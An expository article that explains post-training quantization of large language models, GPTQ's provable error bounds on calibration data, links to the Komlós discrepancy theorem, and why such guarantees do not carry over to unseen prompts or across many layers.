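# Why error guarantees for quantized language models on chosen inputs do not cover new prompts or many layers

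## Quantization, calibration and the parts of a transformer

Quantization replaces a model's numbers with values from a small fixed set, so that each number takes fewer bits. Developers of large language models use it mainly to save memory. The 175 billion weights of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, take up 326 GB at 16 bits each. In *GPTQ*, Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) compressed OPT-175B, an open model of the same size, to about 63 GB at 3 bits per weight, small enough for a single 80 GB graphics processor. Using fewer bits per weight also speeds up text generation, because fetching the weights from memory takes most of the time.

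Post-training quantization reduces the precision of a trained model's weights without retraining it. The simplest version rounds every weight to the closest permitted value. More careful methods, such as GPTQ, choose the rounding so that each layer's output barely changes on a fixed sample of text, and some of these methods have proven bounds on that change. The bounds apply to one layer's output on that sample, whereas a user enters a new prompt and reads output that has passed through dozens of quantized layers.

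### The grid and the step

A code of b bits can take 2^b values, so a 3-bit code has 8 and a 4-bit code has 16. Uniform quantization spaces the permitted weight values evenly along a grid, and the distance between neighbours is the grid step, δ. *When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual method. The weight is divided by δ, rounded to the nearest integer, shifted by an integer offset z, and clipped to the range from 0 to 2^b − 1. The computer stores the resulting code k and converts it back into a number, q = δ(k − z), when it uses the weight. The offset z, or zero point, is the code for a weight of zero. Round-to-nearest applies this method to each weight separately, without looking at any data.

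Rounding moves a weight within the range of the grid by at most δ/2. A weight outside that range moves to the nearest end of the grid, however far away that is, and engineers call the resulting error clipping. For a fixed number of codes, a smaller step δ makes the rounding finer but shortens the grid, so more weights fall outside it. *Integer Quantization* (2026), an introduction for engineers, treats the choice of δ as a balance between rounding and clipping.

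One common choice avoids clipping by setting δ to the largest absolute value among the weights divided by 2^(b−1) − 1. For the four weights below, quantized to 3 bits, the largest absolute value is 0.90, so δ = 0.90/3 = 0.30. The zero point is 0, and the codes run from −4 to 3.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w | 0.62 | −0.35 | 0.08 | −0.90 |
| w/δ | 2.07 | −1.17 | 0.27 | −3.00 |
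| Nearest integer | 2 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Quantized weight q | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0.00 | −0.90 |
| Difference d = w − q | 0.02 | −0.05 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

No entry of d is larger than 0.15, half a step. But a layer uses w only by multiplying its entries by those of an input and adding the products, so the error in that sum is what matters. For the input x = (1, −4, 1, 2), the exact output is 0.30, while the rounded weights give 0, because the three small differences all shift the sum in the same direction.

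Rounding the third weight up to 0.30 instead of down to 0 moves it by 0.22, well over half a step, but the output on x becomes exactly right, at 0.30, because the new error cancels the others. On the input (1, 4, 1, 2), the same change increases the output error from 0.10 with round-to-nearest to 0.40. Methods that choose the rounding on sample inputs rely on this kind of cancellation.

In a real layer a weight vector has thousands of entries, and one large entry can make the grid too coarse for the rest. If the fourth weight had been −9.0, the step would have been 3 and the other three weights would all have become zero. Most current methods therefore split each weight vector into groups of consecutive weights, each with its own step and zero point. With groups of 128 weights, Frantar and colleagues needed about 0.15 extra bits per weight.

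Mathematicians sometimes simplify the grid. *Provable Post-Training Quantization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a b-bit grid with 2^b + 1 values, one more than b bits can encode. For many of its results, it assumes an infinite grid, on which clipping cannot happen.

### Rounding weights and rounding activations

Activations are the numbers that pass between a model's layers while it processes text. Weight-only quantization leaves them at 16 bits. The computer expands the stored weight codes just before each multiplication and calculates in the higher precision. The difference d is then the same for every user and prompt, and the developer can list all its entries before releasing the model. Its effect on the output, x·d, still varies with the input x.

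Rounding the activations as well lets the processor multiply small integers, which is faster when it has a long prompt to read. The activation error arises only when the model processes a prompt. Under static quantization, the developer sets the range of the activation grid in advance using a sample of texts, typically 300 to 500 according to *Integer Quantization*. If a later prompt produces larger activations than the sample did, the quantizer clips them. Dynamic quantization computes the range while the model runs. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) does this separately for each token (a word or word fragment). It divides the largest absolute value in the token's vector by 7, the largest integer in its 4-bit format, and uses the result as the step. Its experiments also shrink the range to nine tenths, which clips some of the largest entries.

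If a token's vector is (0.43, −0.25, 1.40, 0.09), the rounding step is 0.20 and the rounded vector is (0.40, −0.20, 1.40, 0). If the third entry were 14 instead of 1.40, the step would be 2 and the other entries would all round to 0. Language models produce such outliers in a few features, which is why activations are harder to round accurately to 4 bits than weights. Ashkboos and colleagues rotate the vectors, which spreads a large entry over all the features, and build the reverse rotation into the weights. Before rounding, the rotated model computes exactly what the original did.

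With both kinds of rounding in play, write x̂ for the rounded input. The error of one output number splits into two parts:

x·w − x̂·q = x·(w − q) + (x − x̂)·q.

The part x·(w − q) comes from quantizing the weights. It is the only error in weight-only quantization, which includes GPTQ in its original form. The part (x − x̂)·q comes from quantizing the activations and cannot be tabulated in advance, because x̂ depends on the prompt.

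### One token through a block

A transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, is a stack of blocks with the same structure but different weights. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) describes the design in pseudocode. The model splits the text into tokens and looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding. That vector starts the token's residual stream, a vector that every block adds to.

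Inside a block, the token's vector goes through these steps in most current models:

1. Normalization. The model divides the vector by its length (up to a constant) and rescales each entry by a learned factor. This copy goes into the attention part; the stream itself stays as it was.
2. Attention. Three weight matrices turn the normalized vector into a query, a key and a value. The model multiplies the token's query with its own key and the key of every earlier token, divides by a constant, and passes the scores through softmax, a function that exponentiates them and scales them to sum to one. The resulting proportions determine how much of each token's value goes into a weighted sum. Several such heads run side by side, and a fourth matrix mixes their results.
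3. Addition. The mixed result joins the residual stream.
4. Feed-forward part. The model normalizes the stream again and multiplies it by two matrices, "up" and "gate". It applies a nonlinear function to the gate result, multiplies the two results entry by entry, and sends the product through a last matrix, "down".
5. Addition. This result, too, joins the stream, which then enters the next block.

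Attention is the only step in which one token's vector can affect another's. *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) contains a compact formula for the whole block, in which the normalization sits inside the two functions:

new stream = S + Attention(S) + FeedForward(S + Attention(S)),

where S is the stream on arrival. After the last block the model multiplies each stream vector by one more matrix, the linear output projection in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026). This gives one number per candidate next token, its logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts a text, comes from the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that in fact followed; lower is better.

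Quantization concerns the matrix products along this path. Stack the input vectors of one layer as the rows of a matrix X, one row per token and one column per feature. The layer then computes XW, and each column w of W is one neuron, with output Xw. (Frantar and colleagues write the transpose, WX.) In a block of the Llama-2 type, Meta's family of open models, these products occur at seven matrices with four different inputs:

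| Weight matrices | Input X | Result of the product XW |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key, value | Normalized stream | The vectors that attention compares and sums |
| Attention output | Combined results of the heads | The attention part's addition to the stream |
| Up, gate | Stream after attention, normalized | The two factors of the feed-forward part |
| Down | Entry-by-entry product of the factors | The feed-forward part's addition to the stream |

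Zhao and colleagues ran their first experiments on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 112 such matrices, seven in each of its 16 blocks. The models in the GPTQ paper have no gate, so they have six matrices per block. Normalization, softmax and the additions contain no large weight matrices, and methods usually leave them in higher precision. Frantar and colleagues also kept the embedding and the final output matrix of their 3-bit OPT-175B at 16 bits.

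### Calibration

To take Xw into account when choosing the rounding, the developer needs an X. The developer gets it through calibration, which means running sample text through the model and recording the vectors that arrive at each matrix. Frantar and colleagues used 128 random segments of 2,048 tokens each from C4, a collection of text from crawled websites. This gives 128 × 2,048 = 262,144 token vectors for every matrix in the model. These vectors are not independent samples, because tokens in the same segment share a context and the text comes from only 128 passages.

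Later papers have used similar calibration settings. Ashkboos and colleagues also took 128 segments of 2,048 tokens, but from WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. *Rethinking Residual Errors in Compensation-based LLM Quantization* (2026) again uses 128 samples from C4 in its tests on Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba.

On these calibration inputs one can measure the reconstruction error, the difference between a layer's output before and after quantization. For one neuron it is the vector Xw − Xq = Xd, with one entry per token. GPTQ and its relatives try to make the sum of the squared entries small, and this sum has a convenient form:

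‖Xw − Xq‖² = dᵀ(XᵀX)d.

The text affects the sum only through XᵀX, a square table with one row and one column per feature, which records how large each feature tends to be and which features rise and fall together. Frantar and colleagues accumulate this table (times a constant) as they process the text, so they can choose the rounding from the table without keeping each token's vector. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens and adding up over all neurons in the layer gives the reconstruction loss of Zhao and colleagues. A feature that stays near zero throughout the sample contributes almost nothing to the table, so the method can leave a large error in the corresponding weight while barely increasing the loss.

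One could record every layer's inputs by running the sample text through the original model. Frantar and colleagues instead quantize one block, run the sample through the quantized block, and use its outputs as the inputs for quantizing the next. They reported a noticeable improvement for negligible extra computation. With this method, the inputs of later layers already contain the errors of earlier ones. Following Zhang and colleagues, X stands for the inputs in the original model and X̃ for those in the partly quantized one. The two are the same for the first matrices of the first block.

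### What a guarantee has to specify

A guarantee that quantization error is small must specify which inputs it covers, which output it applies to, and what "small" means.

Zhang and colleagues bound ‖Xw − Xq‖ for GPTQ, where X is the matrix of calibration inputs that the algorithm used to choose the quantized weights q. The bound therefore covers only the rows of X. An unseen prompt, meaning any text that was not among the calibration inputs, produces new rows. Covering those rows requires either a bound that holds for every possible input or an assumption about how new text resembles the calibration sample.

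A bound on Xw − Xq covers one matrix product for a given input. The text a user sees depends on the logits, and between that product and the logits are softmax, normalization and all the later matrices, which have rounding errors of their own. A better match at one layer does not necessarily improve the model. Zhao and colleagues found cases in which they lowered the reconstruction loss of a single layer but the model's perplexity on the same calibration text went up.

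When there are many calibration tokens, the average error can be small even if the error on one token is large. Only a bound on the largest error rules this out. Suppose a neuron's squared error, averaged over the 262,144 calibration tokens, is 0.0001, so that a typical error is about 0.01. The squared errors then sum to about 26.2. If a single token accounted for the whole sum, its error would be about 5.12, or 512 times the typical one.

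Zhang and colleagues note that such a bound is useful for logits because the top token stays the same if every logit changes by less than half the gap between the top two. If those two logits are 4.0 and 3.4, for example, errors below 0.3 cannot swap them. A small average error over a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens does not rule out a single error large enough to swap them.

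## What rounding methods guarantee on chosen inputs

For a given matrix X of calibration inputs, the ideal rounding of a neuron's weights w is the grid vector q with the smallest reconstruction error ‖Xw − Xq‖. Finding it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. *Product-Aware Deterministic Rounding for Quantized Matrix Multiplication* (Sao, Miniskar and colleagues, 2026) proves this even for a single input. Suppose the entries of the input are whole numbers, every weight lies exactly halfway between two grid values, and the method may only round each weight up or down. The output error can then be zero only if the entries split into two groups with the same sum, and deciding whether such a split exists is a well-known NP-hard problem. Practical methods therefore look for a good rounding instead of the best one, and a guarantee limits how large the error can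 be.

### How GPTQ rounds a neuron

GPTQ, which some papers call OPTQ, rounds the weights of a neuron one at a time. After rounding a weight to the nearest grid value, it solves a least-squares problem to adjust the weights it has not yet rounded, choosing the real values that bring the output on X closest to the original output Xw. It then rounds the next weight at its adjusted value and repeats the process until all the weights are rounded.

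For example, suppose the inputs are (1, 1) and (1, 0), both weights are 0.4, and the grid is the whole numbers, so δ = 1. The exact outputs are 0.8 and 0.4. Round-to-nearest turns both weights into 0, and the squared errors sum to 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. GPTQ also rounds the first weight to 0, which lowers both outputs by 0.4. The second weight affects only the first output, so GPTQ raises that weight from 0.4 to 0.8, which restores the first output to 0.8. It then rounds the weight to 1, so the weight has moved by 0.6 in total, more than half a step. The outputs are now 1 and 0, and the squared errors sum to 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20, the lowest possible with whole-number weights.

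A program can avoid solving a new least-squares problem at every step by computing the inverse of XᵀX once for the whole layer and factoring it as LLᵀ, where L is a triangular matrix. After rounding weight t to q_t, it adds (q_t − w_t)·L_kt/L_tt to every later weight k. This update is equivalent to solving the least-squares problems, and Zhang and colleagues use that equivalence to analyse the error.

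### The exact error and its bound

Let X_j be the j-th column of X, which lists the values of feature j on all m inputs. Let w′_j be the value of the j-th weight just before GPTQ rounds it, with all earlier corrections included. Rounding it creates the output error (w′_j − q_j)X_j. The later weights can cancel whatever part of this error their own columns can reproduce. Call the remainder of the column X_j^⊥, the part of X_j perpendicular to all later columns. Zhang and colleagues proved that, if no column is a combination of the others, the final error is exactly

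Xw − Xq = Σ_j (w′_j − q_j)·X_j^⊥.

The pieces are perpendicular to one another, because everything that happens after step j stays within the span of the later columns. The squares therefore add up without cross terms:

‖Xw − Xq‖² = Σ_j (w′_j − q_j)²·‖X_j^⊥‖².

In the example, X_1^⊥ is (0, 1) and X_2^⊥ is (1, 0), so the formula gives 0.4²·1 + 0.2²·1 = 0.20, as before.

GPTQ helps most when the later features nearly determine the earlier ones, because ‖X_j^⊥‖ is then small. The last column's rounding error remains in full because no later weights can compensate for it. This explains why practitioners sort the features by decreasing norm before running GPTQ. The longest columns then come first, when many later weights can still compensate, and the shortest come last, when little or no compensation is possible.

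On an infinite grid, each difference w′_j − q_j is at most δ/2 in size, so the formula immediately gives an upper bound on the error. The practical version of the bound contains one more quantity, λ. In real models some features are almost combinations of others, which makes the inverse of XᵀX numerically unstable. GPTQ therefore adds a positive number λ to each diagonal entry of XᵀX. This has the same effect as adding N artificial inputs to the calibration set, each with a single non-zero entry √λ. On the j-th artificial input the output error is √λ·d_j, where d = w − q as before. The total squared error over real and artificial inputs is therefore ‖Xd‖² + λ‖d‖², and Zhang and colleagues proved that

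‖Xd‖² + λ‖d‖² ≤ (δ²/4)·N·C₂².

The factor C₂ depends on X and λ:

C₂² = λ + min{A, ‖X‖_F²/N},

where ‖X‖_F² is the sum of all squared entries of X. When there are at least as many inputs as features, A is the largest squared column norm, max ‖X_j‖². With fewer inputs than features, A is the larger of two maxima. One is the largest ‖X_j‖² among the last m columns. The other is the largest value of λ‖X_j‖²/(σ_j² + λ) among the columns before them, where σ_j is the smallest non-zero singular value of the columns after j. A small λ makes this fraction small, because the later columns can then reproduce almost all of an early one.

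The usual calibration set has 262,144 tokens, far more than the few thousand features of a layer. In that case A is at least the average ‖X‖_F²/N, and the bound becomes

‖Xd‖² + λ‖d‖² ≤ (δ²/4)·(‖X‖_F² + λN).

Apart from the λ term, the mean squared error per token is at most δ²/4 times the mean squared length of a token's input vector. For a layer with N = 4,096 features whose values all have size 1, the root-mean-square error is at most about 32δ. This figure and the others below for inputs of this kind are calculated from the formula.

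In some cases no method can do better. Let X have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, with entries ±1 and all columns perpendicular to one another, and let every weight lie halfway between two grid values. Each weight must move by at least δ/2, and the error from one column cannot cancel the error from another. The root-mean-square error is therefore at least 32δ for every possible q. GPTQ makes no corrections on such data and gives the same result as round-to-nearest.

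GPTQ normally uses X̃, the inputs from the partly quantized model. The bound then covers the difference between X̃w and X̃q, but not the mismatch between Xw and X̃w, which a related method, Qronos, reduces.

### Comparison with round-to-nearest

For round-to-nearest, the corresponding worst-case bound on ‖Xd‖ is (δ/2)·√N·‖X‖_op, where ‖X‖_op is the largest factor by which X can stretch a vector. Zhang and colleagues compare this with the GPTQ bound on a matrix whose columns are all identical, with norm √m. The round-to-nearest error can then reach (δ/2)·N·√m, because the N rounding errors can all push the output in the same direction. For a small λ, the GPTQ bound is about (δ/2)·√(mN), which is 64 times smaller at N = 4,096. The exact formula gives an even smaller error of at most (δ/2)·√m, because every column except the last has a copy later in the sequence, so only the last rounding leaves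 an error.

This comparison concerns worst cases, and rounding errors rarely all align. If the errors of round-to-nearest were independent and spread evenly between −δ/2 and δ/2, each would have a mean square of δ²/12. With 4,096 features of size 1, the typical output error would be √(4,096/12)·δ, or about 18δ, which is less than GPTQ's bound of 32δ. The bound therefore does not prove that GPTQ beats round-to-nearest on a typical neuron. It rules out thousands of small errors adding up on the calibration inputs, and the actual advantage depends on how small the lengths ‖X_j^⊥‖ are for those inputs.

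λ controls how far GPTQ may move the weights to improve the output. As λ grows, the corrections shrink, and in the limit GPTQ becomes round-to-nearest. Frantar and colleagues recommended λ = 0.01·‖X‖_F²/N, one hundredth of the average squared column norm. With this value, the theory of Zhang and colleagues limits the root-mean-square change of a weight to (δ/2)·√101, which works out to about 5δ, compared with at most 0.5δ for round-to-nearest.

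A real grid is finite, so these corrections can move a weight past the end of the grid. Zhang and colleagues expect most weights to stay within a few steps of where they started, but they constructed a matrix on which GPTQ moves a weight outside the original range by order √N·δ, even with a reasonable λ. For N = 4,096, √N is 64. Without λ, they found a case where a weight moves outside the range by order N·δ. A real quantizer would clip such a weight, and the proof for the infinite grid would no longer apply.

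### A bound for every output separately

The bounds so far limit only the error summed over all calibration tokens. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, GPTQ's entire error, of order √N·δ, falls on a single output. With a separate limit on each output, the developer would also know what range the next layer's activation grid needs.

To get such a limit, they replace the rounding step with a random one. A weight at 0.3 of the way from one grid value to the next goes up with probability 0.3 and down with probability 0.7, so its average over many trials equals the original value. GPTQ then corrects the remaining weights as usual. Each rounding now adds an error with mean zero, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the total is no more spread out, in a precise sense, than a Gaussian variable whose variance follows from the lengths ‖X_j^⊥‖. Large deviations of a Gaussian are very rare, so the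 authors can add up the probabilities of a large error over all outputs and still get a small number. For any p > 0,

max_i |(Xw − Xq)_i| ≤ δ·√(2πp·ln N)·C_∞

with probability at least 1 − √2·(m + N)/N^p. The factor C_∞² equals A + λ, with A as above.

Random rounding also reduces how far weights may need to go outside their original range. If λ is about as large as the largest squared column norm, this excess is at most of order √(ln N)·δ, instead of √N·δ. For N = 4,096, √(ln N) is about 2.9, while √N is 64. A smaller excess requires fewer extra grid values and therefore fewer extra bits, which matters most when the grid is already coarse.

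The bound on the output error grows with the number of inputs, m, because each column of X has one entry per input and its norm grows as inputs are added. If all entries have size 1, every column has norm √m. With N = 4,096, λ = 0.01·m and p = 1.5, the largest error is at most 89δ for 100 inputs and 281δ for 1,000 inputs, each with a probability of at least 97%. For the usual 262,144 tokens, p = 2 gives a bound of about 5,260δ at the same probability. This is weaker than the guarantee for plain round-to-nearest, whose error on such inputs never exceeds 4,096 × δ/2 = 2,048δ.

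Zhang and colleagues expect that their results for one layer can also bound the calibration error of a multilayer perceptron, a simpler network without attention, if its nonlinear functions never enlarge a difference by more than a fixed factor. They think the results should extend to transformer layers too, but leave that to future work. They also leave open how the error on calibration data relates to the error on unseen samples, although they take a first step by giving a formula for the average error on new data. They call a direct guarantee for perplexity or for accuracy on downstream tasks an open problem.

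### The Komlós theorem

Suppose again that every weight lies halfway between two grid values. Rounding weight j up or down changes the output by +(δ/2)·X_j or −(δ/2)·X_j, so choosing how to round means choosing a sign for each column X_j. The output error is the sum of these changes, and a method with unlimited time could find the signs that make the sum's largest coordinate, in absolute value, as small as possible.

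János Komlós posed this problem in the early 1980s. He conjectured that there is a constant C such that, for any number of vectors v_1, …, v_n of length at most 1 in any number of dimensions, some choice of signs ε_j = ±1 keeps every coordinate of Σ_j ε_j·v_j between −C and C. Quanta Magazine's *‘Huge Breakthrough’ in the Math of Imbalance* (2026) compares the task to dividing trivia players into two teams, where each player is a vector and each category, such as history or music, is a coordinate. If the conjecture is true, some division always keeps the imbalance in every category within a fixed limit, regardless of how many players or categories there are.

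For four decades, mathematicians had only bounds that grow with the dimension d. *Proving the Komlós Conjecture Slowly* (Hollom, 2026) traces them from Spencer's bound of order log d in 1985, through Banaszczyk's √(log d) in the 1990s, to (log d)^(1/4) in 2026. In September 2026, Guo, Fang and Lu proved the conjecture with the constant C = 3√(2π), about 7.52. They credit an AI system, the Odin Automatic AI Research Agent, with discovering the proof.

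Their argument works backwards from the cube in which the final sum should land. For the last vector, they construct a convex set of points from which either adding or subtracting that vector gives a point in the cube. They repeat this for the vector before it, with the new set in place of the cube, and continue back to the first vector. If the set for the first vector contains the origin, one can start there and choose each sign in turn so that the sum lands in the next set, and finally in the cube. The hard part is showing that none of the sets is empty.

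In *An elementary proof of the Komlós conjecture*, Karingula and Lovett (2026) replace the advanced tools with basic probability and calculus, but get a larger constant, 36. They shrink the vectors to a sixth of their length and look for signs that keep the sum within a cube from −6 to 6 in each coordinate. On this cube they place a probability distribution so smooth that shifting it by any original vector leaves at least two thirds of its mass overlapping with the unshifted copy. Then they use induction on the number of vectors.

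To handle one shrunken vector v, the proof splits the distribution into portions. Each portion can move back into the original distribution by +3v or −3v, though some can move only one of these ways. The overlap ensures that at least a third of the mass can move either way. The induction supplies signs for the other vectors and preserves this share. Then every portion moves back. The mass that can move only one way shifts the average position by at most 2v in either direction, and the rest can be divided between its two destinations so that the total shift is exactly +v or −v. After all the vectors have been handled, their signed sum is the average position of a distribution inside the cube, so no coordinate exceeds 6. Undoing the shrinking raises this bound to 36. Another mathematician, Dahia, has since checked the proof in Lean, a computer language for formal proofs.

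*Tighter Bounds on Komlós Discrepancy* (Akbas and Sra, 2026) lowered the constant to 6.9013. According to Hollom, this is the best upper bound so far, and the best lower bound is 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The theorem bounds only the complete sum. Kintali gave a counterexample to the stronger claim that every partial sum v_1ε_1 + … + v_kε_k can also be kept below a constant. Quantization does not need the stronger claim, because only the finished neuron produces outputs.

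Guo, Fang and Lu proved that good signs exist and then gave an algorithm to find them, but its running time grows roughly as the tenth power of the number of vectors. Akbas and Sra reduced this to O(mn) + Õ(n⁴) operations for n vectors with m coordinates, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Their algorithm always finds signs with a constant of 37.54. It starts from values between −1 and 1 and moves them in small steps until each reaches −1 or 1, while keeping every coordinate of the sum bounded. Akbas and Sra say the steps their proof requires are far too small for practice, so they added a simpler routine that tries a few random choices of signs and returns one only if a careful calculation confirms its bound.

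### From signs to rounded weights

The connection with quantization predates the proof. In *A Greedy Algorithm for Quantizing Neural Networks*, Lybrand and Saab (2020) describe a neuron's output on the m inputs as a walk whose steps are the columns of X, each multiplied by its weight. Quantizing the neuron means finding a second walk that uses grid values as multipliers and ends near the same point. They note that results on signs extend to arbitrary weights, citing a 1986 paper by Lovász and others. DiscQuant, a later method for language models, also draws on discrepancy theory, the field that includes the Komlós problem.

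The extension to arbitrary weights works one binary digit at a time. Let R be the largest column norm, max ‖X_j‖.

1. Write each weight as a whole number of grid steps plus a fraction: w_j = δ(k_j + θ_j), with θ_j between 0 and 1. Write each θ_j in binary with T digits after the point.
2. Take the weights whose last digit is 1. Divide their columns by R, so that none is longer than 1, and let the Komlós theorem supply a sign for each.
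3. Add 2^(−T) to θ_j if the sign is plus and subtract it if the sign is minus. Either way, the last digit becomes 0. Each output changes by at most 7.52·δ·R·2^(−T).
4. Repeat the procedure with digit T − 1, then T − 2, and so on, until every θ_j is 0 or 1.

For example, a weight with θ = 0.625 is 0.101 in binary. The first round moves it to 0.75 or 0.5. From 0.75, the next round moves it to 1 or 0.5, and from 0.5 the last round moves it to 1 or 0.

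The changes of all rounds add up to less than 7.52·δ·R·(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …), so on each of the m inputs

|(Xw − Xq)_i| ≤ 7.52·δ·max ‖X_j‖.

A fraction with infinitely many digits can be cut off after enough digits to make the change in the output as small as one likes. The number of features N does not appear in the bound. Every weight ends at one of its two neighbouring grid values, so no clipping occurs if the grid covers the original weights. With GPTQ, clipping can occur even then.

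Such a rounding would be slow to compute. At N = 4,096, the N⁴ term in the running time of Akbas and Sra's algorithm is about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations for one neuron and one binary digit. GPTQ needs on the order of N³ operations, or 7 × 10¹⁰, for a whole layer of 4,096 neurons. Both figures are calculated from the formulas and ignore constants. Lybrand and Saab had already rejected the discrepancy algorithms of their time as too slow for neural networks. Their own greedy method needs only on the order of N·m operations per neuron, but their guarantee assumes Gaussian data and covers only a network's first layer.

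### Comparison with random rounding

A simple alternative is to round each weight up or down at random, independently and without corrections, with probabilities that make its average equal the original weight. If the entries of X have size 1, the error on one input is a sum of N independent terms with mean zero, each confined to an interval of width δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that this error exceeds t is at most 2·exp(−2t²/(Nδ²)). Summed over m inputs (the union bound), these probabilities total less than 1 for any t above δ·√(N·ln(2m)/2), so some rounding keeps all m errors within that limit.

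The table shows the resulting limits for N = 4,096 and inputs with entries of size 1. All the figures are calculated from the formulas, not measured.

| Limit on the largest error | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 262,144 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komlós theorem, constant 7.52 | 75δ | 238δ | 3,850δ |
| Komlós theorem, constant 6.9013 | 69δ | 218δ | 3,533δ |
| Algorithm of Akbas and Sra, constant 37.54 | 375δ | 1,187δ | 19,220δ |
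| GPTQ with random rounding, at least 97% probability | 89δ | 281δ | 5,260δ |
| Independent random rounding | 104δ | 125δ | 164δ |

The original Komlós constant gives a lower error limit than random rounding for 100 inputs (75δ against 104δ) but a higher one for 1,000 inputs (238δ against 125δ). The two limits cross at about 220 inputs. For m inputs, the Komlós limit grows with √m, while the random-rounding limit grows only with √(ln(2m)). The random-rounding limit is also proportional to √N, where N is the number of features, so the Komlós limit stays lower for more inputs in a wider layer. With 16,384 features, the limits cross at about 1,100 inputs. At the usual calibration size, the Komlós limit is higher than the 2,048δ that the error from round-to-nearest can never exceed.

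The random-rounding figures guarantee only that a suitable rounding exists. For a single attempt to succeed with 97% probability, the limit must rise to about 134δ for 100 inputs and 151δ for 1,000. GPTQ with random rounding is still better for 100 inputs, with a limit of 89δ, close to the Komlós theorem's, but for 1,000 inputs it too is worse.

When there are fewer inputs than features, a neuron has more weights (N) than outputs to preserve (m), so several weights can change together without changing any output. A method from Sao and colleagues moves the weights in such a direction until one reaches a grid value, fixes that weight, and looks for another direction. It can continue until at most m weights remain between grid values. Up to this point, the outputs on X are exactly those of the original neuron, and only rounding the remaining weights adds error.

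Rounding those m weights at random gives a limit of δ·√(m·ln(2m)/2), which is about 16δ for 100 inputs and 62δ for 1,000. Both are far below the limits from the Komlós theorem. For entries of size 1, the Komlós limit, with its constant of 7.52, would be lower only with more than 10⁴⁸ inputs. If the entries are very uneven, the Komlós limit can be lower with fewer inputs, because it depends on the column norms, while the random-rounding limit depends on the largest row among the remaining columns.

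Sao and colleagues finish their own method differently, by rounding the remaining weights one at a time in whichever direction gives the smaller expected squared error. Without clipping, this guarantees ‖Xd‖² ≤ (δ²/4)·r·R², where r is the rank of X (the number of linearly independent columns). For 100 inputs with entries of size 1, the root-mean-square error is at most 5δ, compared with about 32δ from the general GPTQ bound.

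They tested the procedure on artificial data, in the reverse problem of rounding an activation vector for a fixed block of weights. With 1,024 entries to round and a block of rank 16, the median squared error was about 1/90 of the error from round-to-nearest. Their unoptimized program took 76 milliseconds per vector, compared with 0.002 for round-to-nearest.

The advantage disappears as the calibration set grows. Once X has N independent rows, the method can no longer adjust the weights without changing some output. A larger calibration set covers more inputs, but the guarantee for each of them gets weaker. The matrix with 4,096 perpendicular columns shows that better proofs could not fully prevent this. Every possible rounding has an error of at least 32δ on at least one of those 4,096 inputs, while for any 100 of them some rounding keeps all the errors below about 16δ.

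## Why an input outside the chosen set can have a large error

Even a neuron with four weights can be exact on some inputs and badly wrong on others after rounding. Let all four weights be ½ and let the grid contain only 0 and 1, so that every weight lies halfway between two grid values. The chosen inputs are (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), with exact outputs 2 and 0. The roundings q = (1, 1, 0, 0) and q′ = (1, 0, 0, 1) both reproduce these outputs. They differ on two new inputs, in the last two rows:

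| Input | Exact output | Output with q | Output with q′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, −1, −1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The calibration data give no reason to choose one rounding over the other. Both have zero reconstruction error on these data, and both move every weight by ½, so GPTQ's extra term λ‖d‖² is also the same for both.

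The errors cancel because, in every chosen input, the first feature equals the third and the second equals the fourth. The error on an input x is ½(x₃ − x₁) + ½(x₄ − x₂) for q and ½(x₃ − x₁) + ½(x₂ − x₄) for q′. Both are zero when these equalities hold. A new input that breaks either equality can produce an error for q, q′ or both, depending on how its features differ.

No other rounding avoids the problem. Of the 16 possible roundings, eight are off by 1 on all four inputs in the table. The other eight are off by 2 on one input and exact on the remaining three.

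### The fixed sum of squared errors

For each of the 16 roundings, the squared errors on the four inputs add up to 4. The reason is that the inputs are perpendicular to one another and each has squared length 4. In general, take N perpendicular inputs z₁, …, z_N with N features each and squared length N. Divided by √N, they form a complete set of axes for the space, and by Pythagoras the squared length of d is the sum of its squared coordinates along those axes. Therefore

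Σ_i (z_i·d)² = N‖d‖².

The sum depends only on the length of d, which is why the root-mean-square error could not fall below 32δ in the earlier example with 4,096 such inputs and weights halfway between grid values. If a rounding removes the error on m of the N inputs, the whole sum comes from the other N − m. In the earlier example, if each weight moves to a neighbouring grid value, a rounding that is exact on half the inputs has a root-mean-square error of about 45δ on the other half. If it were exact on all but one input, the error on that input would be 2,048δ.

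The sum shrinks only if d does. An extra bit per weight roughly halves δ, which cuts the sum to about a quarter. On a given grid, round-to-nearest gives the smallest possible ‖d‖ because it minimizes the size of every entry of d. GPTQ moves some weights further than round-to-nearest does, to improve the outputs on the calibration inputs, so its sum over a full set of perpendicular inputs is never smaller.

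In the earlier example with two weights of 0.4, GPTQ lowered the error on the chosen inputs by rounding the weights to (0, 1) instead of the nearest values, (0, 0). On the input (1, −1), this raised the error from 0 to 1.0, a full grid step. On the perpendicular input (1, 1), the error changed from 0.8 to −0.2. The sum of squared errors over these two inputs therefore rose from 0.64 with round-to-nearest to 1.04 with GPTQ.

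Calibration can still be worthwhile, because the sum counts all directions equally, while inputs from real text have larger components in some directions than in others. Error moved into a direction where no prompt's inputs have a component does not change the output for any prompt. Lybrand and Saab likewise say they want w − q to lie in or near the null space of X, the set of vectors that X turns into zero.

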